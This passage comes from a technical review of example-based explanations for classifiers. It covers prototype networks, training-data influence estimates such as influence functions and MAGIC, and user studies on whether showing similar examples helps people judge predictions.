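| Simpler version without a negative prototype | 0.62 |

The negative prototype probably helps the classifier more than the reader, because readers can't tell from one ordinary news sentence why another is free of propaganda.

Rescaling the distances also made the explanations more varied. Das and colleagues took the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes, for a maximum of 100 different sentences. They got 88 with rescaling but only 17 without it, so without rescaling many prototypes would have shared the same examples.

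### Matches that people cannot see

ProtoPNet's explanation depends on the reader seeing the likeness that the network measured. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this can fail because closeness between embeddings is different from likeness between images. In two experiments on ProtoPNet, they found that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts could each distort the comparison and produce incoherent decisions.

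Suppose a faint change to the pixels moves a patch's embedding so that its squared distance from a prototype drops from 1 to 0.01. Under the similarity formula, the score rises from 0.7 to 4.6, although a person may see no difference between the two versions of the photograph. The explanation then pairs the patch with a prototype that it doesn't resemble.

Someone has to design crafted noise, so that experiment mainly concerns deliberate attacks. The JPEG result is more worrying for ordinary use, because photographs from different cameras, websites or hospitals are often compressed differently. If compression correlates with class in the training set, a network may learn to use it. A prototype of a bird's wing could then match another wing partly because both images were heavily compressed.

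The score still determines the prediction in these cases, so the explanation is faithful. But Goodman's problem remains, because "this looks like that" leaves open in what respect the two are alike.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, had already proposed a way to supply the respect. They alter the photograph in five ways and see how much each change lowers the similarity score:

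- For hue, they shift the colours.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bend the picture along a wave.
- For texture, they apply a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps the outlines.

The importance of a characteristic for one photograph is the original score minus the score after changing that characteristic. Suppose a patch scores 4.0 against a prototype, 3.8 after changing its hue and 1.5 after smoothing its texture. Hue has an importance of 0.2 and texture 2.5, so the match depends mostly on texture.

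Nauta and colleagues also calculate a general importance for each prototype by averaging over the training set, weighting each photograph by its original similarity to the prototype. The weights are needed because most training photographs don't contain the part that the prototype shows. For example, changing the colours of a photograph with no orange beak hardly affects its score against an orange-beak prototype, so an unweighted average would make hue look unimportant.

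In one example, ProtoPNet matches a greenish patch of a spotted catbird with a patch of a different colour from another species. The scores show that hue was unimportant and that texture, contrast and shape produced the match, which fits the bird's dotted pattern. Without the scores, a person would probably think the prototype stood for green plumage.

This method works well when it is unclear whether a prototype stands for a colour or a pattern. It is weaker against Hoffmann and colleagues' cases, because it can attribute a match only to five characteristics that people already have names for. Smoothing a photograph may remove compression artefacts along with the texture of feathers, so the method could attribute a match to texture when it depended on the file format. Detecting this error would require adding compression as a sixth change.

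### Whole images again

ProtoPNet works best when the same parts recur in a recognisable form, as they do in birds. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are smaller and more varied, and Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, argue that matching patches often gives unconvincing explanations there. Their network, EMN, goes back to whole training images and stores 2,000 of them, each with one embedding for the picture and one for its label.

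EMN starts by giving every stored image the same weight. Over 24 rounds, it mixes the input's embedding with the weighted embeddings of the stored images, and recalculates the weights according to how well each stored image fits the result. Meanwhile, it uses the same weights to build up a class estimate from the stored labels. The explanation is the three images with the largest final weights.

The input affects the class estimate only through those weights, so EMN is close to an instance-based classifier. Its explanation is still an approximation, because the estimate accumulates weights from earlier rounds while the reader sees only the last ones, and because images outside the top three can also contribute. A term in the training objective encourages the weights to concentrate on about three images.

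EMN's stored images are also prototypes only in a loose sense, because Kim and Ha fix them in advance but pick them at random, not to represent anything. In effect, EMN looks for neighbours in a sample of the training set, and storing more images gives closer matches, as it would for k-NN.

Kim and Ha measure visual likeness with LPIPS and DISTS. LPIPS passes two pictures through a trained neural network and compares their embeddings, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. A lower value means a closer likeness. DISTS is a similar measure that combines structure and texture. The table compares EMN with the best of four other prototype networks on each measure, and the best network isn't always the same one. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and CUB-200 is the set of birds that Chen and colleagues used.

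| Dataset | LPIPS, EMN | LPIPS, best other | Accuracy, EMN | Accuracy, best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.538 | 0.623 | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.566 | 0.611 | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | 0.170 | 0.233 | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| HAM10000 | 0.350 | 0.469 | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| CUB-200 | 0.644 | 0.677 | 68.7% | 74.1% |

EMN's images are closer to the input on all five datasets, but it is the most accurate only on skin lesions. Some of the comparisons also look unfair to the older networks. Kim and Ha report an accuracy of 22.4% for ProtoPNet on birds, which is too low to expect good prototypes from it, while Chen and colleagues reported at least 72.7% even on uncropped photographs.

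In their most interesting test, Kim and Ha trained the networks on 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, each made up of five narrower ones, and kept the narrower labels hidden. They checked how often the top prototype belonged to the same narrow class as the input. It did 39.9% of the time for EMN and 19.5% for the next best network. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%, but a network that always found the right broad class and then picked at random within it would score about 20%. By that standard, the second network's prototypes reflect little more than the broad class, while EMN's also reflect some finer likeness.

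### Prototypes without training data

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains an existing classifier by generating pictures, for cases where the training pictures are private or no longer exist. The generated pictures aren't training instances, so ProDG is only loosely an example-based method. Poché and colleagues leave generated examples out of their survey, partly because the examples may be unrealistic and partly because generating them means using one model to explain another.

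ProDG works on the classifier's channels, the separate outputs of its last convolutional layer:

1. Mix the channels into the same number of new ones, with the aim that each should respond to a single visual concept.
2. For each new channel, adjust the input to an image generator until its pictures activate that channel strongly and the others weakly.
3. For a photograph to be explained, find the channels that add most to the score of the predicted class.
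4. Show generated pictures for those channels, with a box around the area where the channel is most active.

The mixing is a matrix U whose transpose is its inverse. If Φ is the original channels and W is the classifier's final weights, replacing Φ by UΦ and W by WUᵀ leaves the class scores unchanged, because WUᵀUΦ = WΦ. A ResNet-50 classifier therefore has the same accuracy on ImageNet, 80.8%, before and after mixing. Borycki and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of faithfulness. It ensures that they are explaining the right classifier, but not that the pictures show everything a channel responds to. A channel that responds to the generated tortoise shells might also respond to cobblestones. The generator can also draw only what it has learned to draw, which Borycki and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for specialised subjects.

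ProDG uses LPIPS for the opposite purpose from EMN. Borycki and colleagues compare pictures generated for the same channel and want a high value, which means the generator isn't repeating one picture. They report values between 0.61 and 0.64. But pictures with nothing in common would also score high, so a high value can't show that the pictures share a concept.

Borycki and colleagues asked people to rate how closely the prototypes resembled the input, on a five-point scale, and to rank three methods by how well they explained a prediction. ProDG had the best average rank, 1.85, compared with 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC, which both take their prototypes from real pictures. The paper reports that ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. This can't be right, because the test depends on the gap in rank, and the gap to EPIC is larger. Borycki and colleagues may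 have misread their diagram. The study also used only three photographs from each of two datasets, so ProDG's small lead over InfoDisent means little.

Kim and Ha say that human judgement would be the ideal test of likeness and that they used automatic measures because a human study wasn't feasible. This is reasonable for comparing thousands of retrieved images. A large difference in LPIPS, such as the one on skin lesions, probably reflects a difference people would notice. A small one, such as 0.644 against 0.677 on birds, needs checking with people.

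LPIPS is also based on a neural network's embeddings, so it may have the same weaknesses that Hoffmann and colleagues found in ProtoPNet. It gives a single number for the whole picture, so two photographs of lesions can have a low LPIPS because the surrounding skin is alike. Human ratings would reveal this mistake, since a dermatologist would compare only the lesions' borders.

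## Training examples that influenced the model without resembling the input

Neighbours and prototypes explain a prediction with training instances that resemble the input. A training instance can also change a prediction without resembling the input. A neural network fits one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to all its training data, so a training photograph of a dog can affect how the network classifies a fish.

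The most direct way to measure influence is by removal:

1. Train the model on the full training set and record its prediction f(x) for the input x.
2. Remove training instance i and train the model again from the start.
3. Record the new prediction, f₋ᵢ(x). The influence of instance i on the prediction is f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x).

The similarity of two photographs depends only on the photographs and the distance formula, but a training example's influence on a prediction also depends on the model, how it was trained and all the other training examples.

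### Three points and a line

Here is an example with a single parameter. The model is y = θx, which predicts a number, not a class. The training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 0), and the least-squares fit is

θ = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i² = (1 + 4 + 0) / (1 + 4 + 100) = 5/105

At x = 2, the model predicts about 0.095. This is what happens if we remove each point and fit the line again:

| Point removed | New θ | New prediction at x = 2 | Change |
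| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 4/104 | 0.077 | −0.018 |
| (2, 2) | 1/101 | 0.020 | −0.075 |
| (10, 0) | 5/5 | 2 | +1.905 |

The point (2, 2) has the same input as the one we are predicting for, so it would be the nearest neighbour under any sensible distance, but removing it hardly changes the prediction. The farthest point, (10, 0), has about 25 times as much influence, because a line through the origin has to stay almost flat to pass near it. If we explained the prediction of 0.095 by showing (2, 2), a reader would wonder why the model didn't predict 2.

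### Estimating influence without retraining

Measuring the influence of each of 50,000 training images by removing it would take 50,000 retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid this with a technique from robust statistics. They calculate how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in a training example's weight, then extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing the example.

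Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an instance. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training instances. After removing training instance z, the change in the loss on a test input is approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction and strength of that instance's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero if the model already fits z well.
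- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse gives z more influence in directions where the training data offer little resistance.
- ∇L(z_test) shows how the loss on the test input responds to a change in the parameters.
- 1/n is the share of the average loss that belongs to one instance.

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing an example z shifts the minimum, and the parameters change by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this change by ∇L(z_test) estimates how much the test loss would change. If the result is positive, the loss would rise without z, so z helped with this input.

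Every term in the formula can be computed from the trained model, so no retraining is needed. But the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. Instead, they approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test input, then combine it with the gradient of each training instance.

If we use the prediction instead of the loss, the formula gives changes of −0.018, −0.073 and +0.091 for the three points. The first two are almost exact, but the last is 21 times too small. The formula uses the curvature of the full training set, and (10, 0) contributes 100 of its 105 units. Removing that point leaves only 5 units, so the line moves much more than the formula predicts. In a large training set, a single instance rarely contributes so much of the curvature.

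Neural networks also violate the formula's assumptions that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, after removing an image, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, so the comparison left out the effect of a new random initialization.

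Another experiment compared two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and training images far from the input had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was a large image network with only its last layer retrained. For one fish that both classified correctly, some of the training images that helped the network most were of dogs, although the network didn't represent them as similar to the fish.

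### Representer points

Influence functions estimate what would happen without an instance. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, instead split the score that a network gives a class into contributions from its training instances:

s_j(x) = Σ_i α_ij (h_i · h_x)

Here s_j(x) is the score for class j, and h_i and h_x are the last-layer embeddings of training instance i and the input. Their dot product is the similarity measure. For the loss that most classifiers use, the coefficient is

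α_ij = (y_ij − p_ij) / (2λn)

where y_ij is 1 if instance i has label j and 0 otherwise, p_ij is the probability that the network gives class j for that instance, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer.

Suppose the network gives one training photograph of a cat a probability of 0.60 for "cat" and another 0.99. These fall short of 1 by 0.40 and 0.01, so if both photographs are equally similar to the input, the first adds 40 times as much to the score for "cat". If the network gives a training photograph of a dog a probability of 0.30 for "cat", that photograph has a negative coefficient and lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues call training examples that raise a score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

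In one example, a network mistakes an antelope for a deer. Many of the inhibitory training images contain antelopes alongside other animals but are labeled as the other animal. Training on these images apparently made the network less likely to predict "antelope". Showing only the most similar deer images would not have revealed this.

The sum is exact only if the last layer was trained with the penalty to a point where the gradient is zero. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs, which worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. An instance's contribution to the score differs from the effect of removing it, because retraining without it would also change the other coefficients and possibly the embeddings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes a related limit, that representer points depend only on the representation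 at the final layer, while influence functions use the whole model.

### Examples that look right

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared ways of choosing the most relevant training instance for a prediction. They used three tests:

- In the model randomisation test, they rank the training instances for the same input using a trained network and one with random parameters. If the rankings are alike, the measure ignores what the network has learned.
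- In the identical class test, the top training instance should have the class that the model predicted.
- In the identical subclass test, they randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train the model on those. If the input is a cat, the top instance should also be a cat, not merely another member of the same large class.

They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables, with logistic regression and neural networks. These are the average results for some of the measures:

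| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity, all layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
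| Relative influence function | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the expected score of a random choice as 1/C for C equally common classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10. Influence functions scored above chance, but the training example they ranked highest usually had the wrong class.

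This happened mainly because a few training instances had enormous gradients. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a very long gradient can score highest even if it points in almost the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, the influence function selected the same truck for an airplane, a frog and a bird. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it avoids this problem. The relative influence function does the same for influence scores and gave much better results.

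Cosine similarity of gradients has another advantage in the class test, because an instance's gradient depends on its label. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression the measure is the product of two cosines, one for the inputs and one for the model's errors. The error cosine is never negative when the classes match, but it can be when they differ. The 99.6% therefore comes partly from the labels, which the embedding measures don't use. The subclass result is more impressive, because the errors alone did no better than chance there.

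Hanawa and colleagues intend the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility. They worry that people who see "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" will think the model is wrong and ignore a correct prediction. But a photograph of a dog that helped a network recognise a fish fails the class test even if retraining confirms its influence. The photograph may have helped by moving the boundary between the two classes, but nothing in it shows this. A measure that always picks fish would give explanations that are easier to accept, but it would hide the dog photograph's influence.

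The truck might really affect many predictions, as (10, 0) does for the line, or the approximation might be exaggerating its influence. None of the three tests can show which is true, because none involves removing training examples and retraining the model.

The reason a training example was influential can also be immediately clear. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a training set of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such mistake, those four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A reader can see the connection because "child" is an engineered attribute in the table.

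### Checking the estimates by retraining

An earlier study by Basu and colleagues, which *IMU* (2025) summarises, found that influence estimates for deep networks often failed to predict what retraining would do. Researchers now usually check such estimates with the linear datamodelling score, or LDS:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, such as 300 random halves.
2. Train the model on each subset and record its output for a test input.
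3. Predict each output by adding up the estimated influences of the instances in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the test inputs.

A score of 1 means the estimates put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. The test takes hundreds of training runs, so researchers use it on fairly small models.

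In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report the best results. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and predicted the resulting loss on test inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, their method scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate the exact derivative that other methods approximate. Its success suggests that much of the earlier error came from those approximations. It still extrapolates linearly, and its scores fall as more data are removed. These tests removed up to 20% of the data.

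The comparison also suits MAGIC because it tests predictions about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random start and the order of the training data, so they can predict how that model would have changed, while the earlier methods predict the average over many training runs. Predicting the change in a particular model is the right goal for explaining a decision that model has made. But MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of a full training run for each test input. This takes about 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and would be impractical for explaining every output of a large language model.

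Unless the random start is fixed, training noise limits how well any estimate can do. An example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next (Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray, 2025, *f-INE*). Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise as λ, the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of training subset. The median λ was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 network, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model. For the typical CIFAR-10 image, the random start and other chance factors mattered more than which half of the training set the network saw.

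Vary and colleagues show that averaging R training runs per subset multiplies the ordinary correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10, where λ = 3.43, even perfect estimates would score about 0.48 with one run and 0.77 with five, so a low score is partly due to noise in the test. Noise matters much less for GPT-2, where perfect estimates would score about 0.96 with five runs. EK-FAC, one of the best-known approximations to influence functions, scored 0.464 on GPT-2, even after averaging over ten models.

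An LDS can be perfect even when the predicted changes are the wrong size. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that rank correlation doesn't measure size. The estimates for the three-point line put the removals in the right order, so their rank correlation is 1, but the largest estimate is 21 times too small. A good LDS is therefore not enough to support an explanation such as "without this photograph, the score would fall by 0.2".

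Embedding similarity is a poor measure of influence, so an input's nearest neighbours in embedding space are not necessarily the cause of the network's output. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tested several methods on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that earlier methods based on comparing representations had low LDS scores.

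LDS also evaluates sums over thousands of instances, whereas a reader sees perhaps the top ten. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined the top ten directly in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence estimates identified the removed sentences for test items that only the full model got right.

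With the best influence estimates, up to 86% of the top ten training examples had the target pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while a keyword search that didn't use the model found the right pattern every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities involved, such as Paris and France.

Not all of these misses are errors. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", even though the sentence contains no reflexive. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other sentences retrieved for the grammatical patterns were related to them in similar ways. They didn't retrain the model without those sentences, so we don't know how much each one helped.

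Repeated information makes the influence of a single training example even harder to interpret. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy in the training text lowers the performance of attribution methods. The three-point line shows why removing an example also becomes less informative. If the training set contains (10, 0) twice, the prediction at x = 2 is 0.049. Removing one copy raises it only to 0.095, but removing both raises it to 2. Removing either copy alone has little effect because the other remains, so a ranking of single examples can miss a group that determines the prediction.

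## What people gain from being shown examples

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. They can also learn how a classifier behaves and still be no better at the task themselves. Researchers therefore measure three things:

- Preference is which explanation people choose when they see more than one.
- Understanding of the model is how well people can predict its output or tell when it is wrong.
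- Decision quality is how often people reach the right answer themselves when they have the explanation.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the tests in 32 earlier papers, leaving out people's ratings of how useful an explanation was. They found that every test measured what people knew about the correct answer, the model's answer or the model's errors. Understanding the model and deciding well overlap when there are only two classes and people can see the prediction, because anyone who knows that the prediction is wrong also knows the right answer. With 120 dog breeds, someone who knows that "husky" is wrong still has 119 breeds to choose from.

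Many researchers don't measure what people gain from explanations. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites a count of recent papers in which 97% said explanations serve users, but most included no user study.

Most of the experiments below used classifiers that newer models have surpassed. Those classifiers' error rates are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but people's reactions to a row of similar pictures have probably changed much less.

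### Which explanation people choose

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) ran four online studies with 455 participants in total. Each question showed an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and participants picked the explanation they thought was better. Removing careless responses left 4,970 choices.

The inputs were small photographs from CIFAR-10, tweets classified by sentiment, one-second recordings of spoken words, and ECG traces of heartbeats. The example-based explanation showed the training instances with the most similar embeddings at the network's last convolutional layer. The alternatives included LIME, SHAP, two kinds of heatmap (Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps), and Anchor, which gives a short rule. The table shows how often participants chose each explanation when it was one of the two offered. Each explanation was paired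 with all the others equally often, so every column averages 50%.

| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

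The heartbeat result is a reason to treat a strong preference for examples, in the other results too, as weak evidence that people understand the prediction. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected most participants to be unable to read an ECG, so they supplied the true label in the attention-check questions. These participants still chose examples almost as often as they did for photographs. They could see that two traces had the same shape, but most presumably couldn't tell whether that shape had anything to do with an abnormal heartbeat.

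Tweets were the exception, perhaps because LIME highlighted words, which participants could already read, and because the neighbours were less convincing. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest texts could seem unrelated to the input. In their illustration, the network labels "Cooking with my stepfather" as positive, and a reader has to search for what it shares with its neighbours, which are tweets about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party.

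The experiment can't separate these reasons, because it used only one way of choosing neighbours. Su and colleagues later found much more sensible neighbours with better language models, so examples might help people more today. But the examples' length is unlikely to be the problem, since a tweet takes seconds to read.

Either way, the result is evidence against treating text and images alike. Examples are readable in both cases, but for text, highlighted words are a readable alternative.

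Stefanowski describes a more recent survey of preferences by his student Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 people looked at photographs of familiar animals, such as pandas and crocodiles. For each photograph they saw up to six explanations and could choose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, compared with 763 for ACE, which finds visual concepts, and 643 for RISE, which finds important regions by masking parts of the picture.

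Frackowiak had converted every explanation into marked regions on the animal's photograph, so the survey shows which regions people liked. Although the result seems to favor prototypes, it gives little evidence about whether people would have liked seeing the training patches behind ProtoPNet's choice. People with no experience of explanation methods preferred ACE.

The choices also followed what people expected to see. For example, ProtoPNet did well among respondents who had named stripes as an important feature of tigers and zebras. People may have favored explanations that agreed with their own reasons, which can differ from the classifier's.

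### Telling right labels from wrong ones

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people spot a classifier's errors. About half of the 320 lay users in the study worked with photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 varied classes, and the rest with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 network gave it and the network's confidence in that label. Some groups also saw an explanation. Everyone then said whether the label was right.

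One explanation showed the three nearest training photographs. Another was GradCAM, which produces a heatmap of important regions. These are the average accuracies:

| What people saw with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant difference between people shown neighbours and people shown only the classifier's confidence, although that gap is slightly larger than the one with GradCAM. On dog images, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than people given no explanation.

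All of the dog groups scored below the roughly 67% that someone would have scored by answering "no" every time. A third of the test photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third had been adversarially altered and also had wrong labels.

Separating right labels from wrong ones shows what the neighbours did. This table covers only the unaltered photographs:

| Task and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
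| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% |
| ImageNet, neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.56% | 33.01% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped with both kinds of label. In one case, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The three nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a viewer could see that the label was wrong.

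Neighbours made people more willing to accept any label for a dog. People accepted about 67% of the wrong labels, up from 58% when shown confidence alone. A layperson may not know which small differences separate one breed from another, so three similar dogs can look like confirmation even if they belong to the wrong breed.

This greater willingness to accept labels can help or harm, depending on how often the classifier is right. For the dogs in the table, people who saw neighbours accepted right labels 4.4 percentage points more often and rejected wrong ones 8.7 points less often. Neighbours would therefore improve people's overall accuracy if the network were right more than about 66% of the time, given the same mix of easy and hard photographs.

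ResNet-34 correctly labelled about 77% of the dog photographs from which the researchers drew their sample. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs, people shown neighbours did best on dogs after all, scoring 82.88%. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.14%, and people who weren't shown neighbours scored lower than the rule.

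The same experiment can support using neighbours for dogs or avoiding them, depending on the task. The 82.88% figure is more relevant when someone has to sort many photographs and a few mistakes don't matter. If the person is there to catch the classifier's errors, it matters more that participants missed two-thirds of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six shown neighbours averaged 76.67% accuracy, and the five shown GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. We can't conclude much from groups this small, but the experts shown neighbours did hardly better than the lay users.

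### Neighbours from a single class

Nguyen and colleagues took all three neighbours from the class the network predicted. If the network classifies a Gordon setter as a mountain dog, the user sees the three most similar mountain dogs, even when the 50 closest photographs in the training set are all Gordon setters.

An ordinary k-NN explanation would reveal this problem through the neighbours' labels. When every neighbour has the predicted label, the user can only find the error by comparing the pictures. This is easy for a lorikeet and a bee-eater but hard for two breeds with nearly the same coat.

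Showing only examples from the predicted class has one advantage. Users see the best matches in that class, so if even these look wrong, they have a good reason to reject the label. But this helps only users who can recognise a bad match, and they probably need the least help.

The confidence-only group also saw some examples. Before each question, everyone saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training photographs from it. The gain of 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet therefore came from adding the nearest examples to three random ones. The gain over seeing no examples at all could be larger.

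The experiment tested whether seeing similar pictures helps people judge a label. ResNet-34 classified the photographs without using these neighbours, so they were an after-the-fact explanation.

### Marking the parts that match

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested classifiers that do use the neighbours. Their plain k-NN classifier takes a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs and shows up to five that have the winning label. Two other classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, add a comparison of image parts:

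1. Find the 50 training photographs with the embeddings closest to the input's.
2. Divide each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and match patches of the input with patches of the training photograph.
3. Rank the 50 photographs again by the similarity of their five best pairs of patches.
4. Take a vote among the top 20.
5. Show up to five photographs with the winning label, and mark the five matching patches in each.

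The two classifiers differ in how they match the patches. To isolate the effect of the marks, the researchers also showed two groups the re-ranked neighbours without marks. About 60 people tested each version on ImageNet, and about 60 tested each on photographs of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were wrong, so accepting every label would have scored 50%.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
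| None (ResNet-50 label and confidence) | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Plain k-NN neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr, marked patches | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| EMD-Corr, no marks | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr, marked patches | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr, no marks | 77.56% | 65.72% |

Marking the parts that the classifier compared raised people's accuracy on birds by about four percentage points but made no significant difference on ImageNet. Most people already know how a parachute differs from a toaster, so they gain little from the marks, which are more useful for similar birds because they show people where to look.

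For birds, people shown CHM-Corr's marks rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for people given no explanation and 33.22% for people shown plain neighbours. The last group's overall score implies that they also accepted about 96% of the right labels. As with the dogs, plain neighbours led people to accept most labels, whether right or wrong.

The marks helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, and didn't just make them more suspicious. People with CHM-Corr accepted 86% of right labels and 47% of wrong ones, a gap of 39 points. The gap was 31 points with no explanation and about 30 with plain neighbours.

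In one example, both k-NN and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw k-NN's plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked neighbours rejected it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that CHM-Corr's pictures were more varied, which gave people more chances to notice a difference. They also think that marks on background or other uninformative patches may have made people doubt the classifier, which would be reasonable.

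People did best on ImageNet without any explanation, which is surprising because neighbours had improved accuracy in the 2021 experiment. This may be because everyone in 2021 judged the same classifier, while each classifier in 2022 had its own test photographs and errors. If ResNet-50's errors happened to be easier to notice, the group without explanations had an easier task. The comparison between marked and unmarked neighbours is more reliable because both use the same classifier.

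The researchers also calculated what would happen if a classifier decided the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. ResNet-50 without explanations gave the best combined accuracy, 88.63% on ImageNet and 87.45% on birds. CHM-Corr reached 87.89% and 86.25%. Its users were better at judging bird labels, but its classifier was less accurate, which lowered the combined accuracy by more than the users' better judgments raised it.

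### Believing a prediction because of its prototypes

ProtoPNet also compares parts of a bird, but it uses prototypes chosen in advance. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, two heatmap methods and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. Participants believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For the other three methods, they believed between 57.6% and 67.2% of the wrong predictions for birds.

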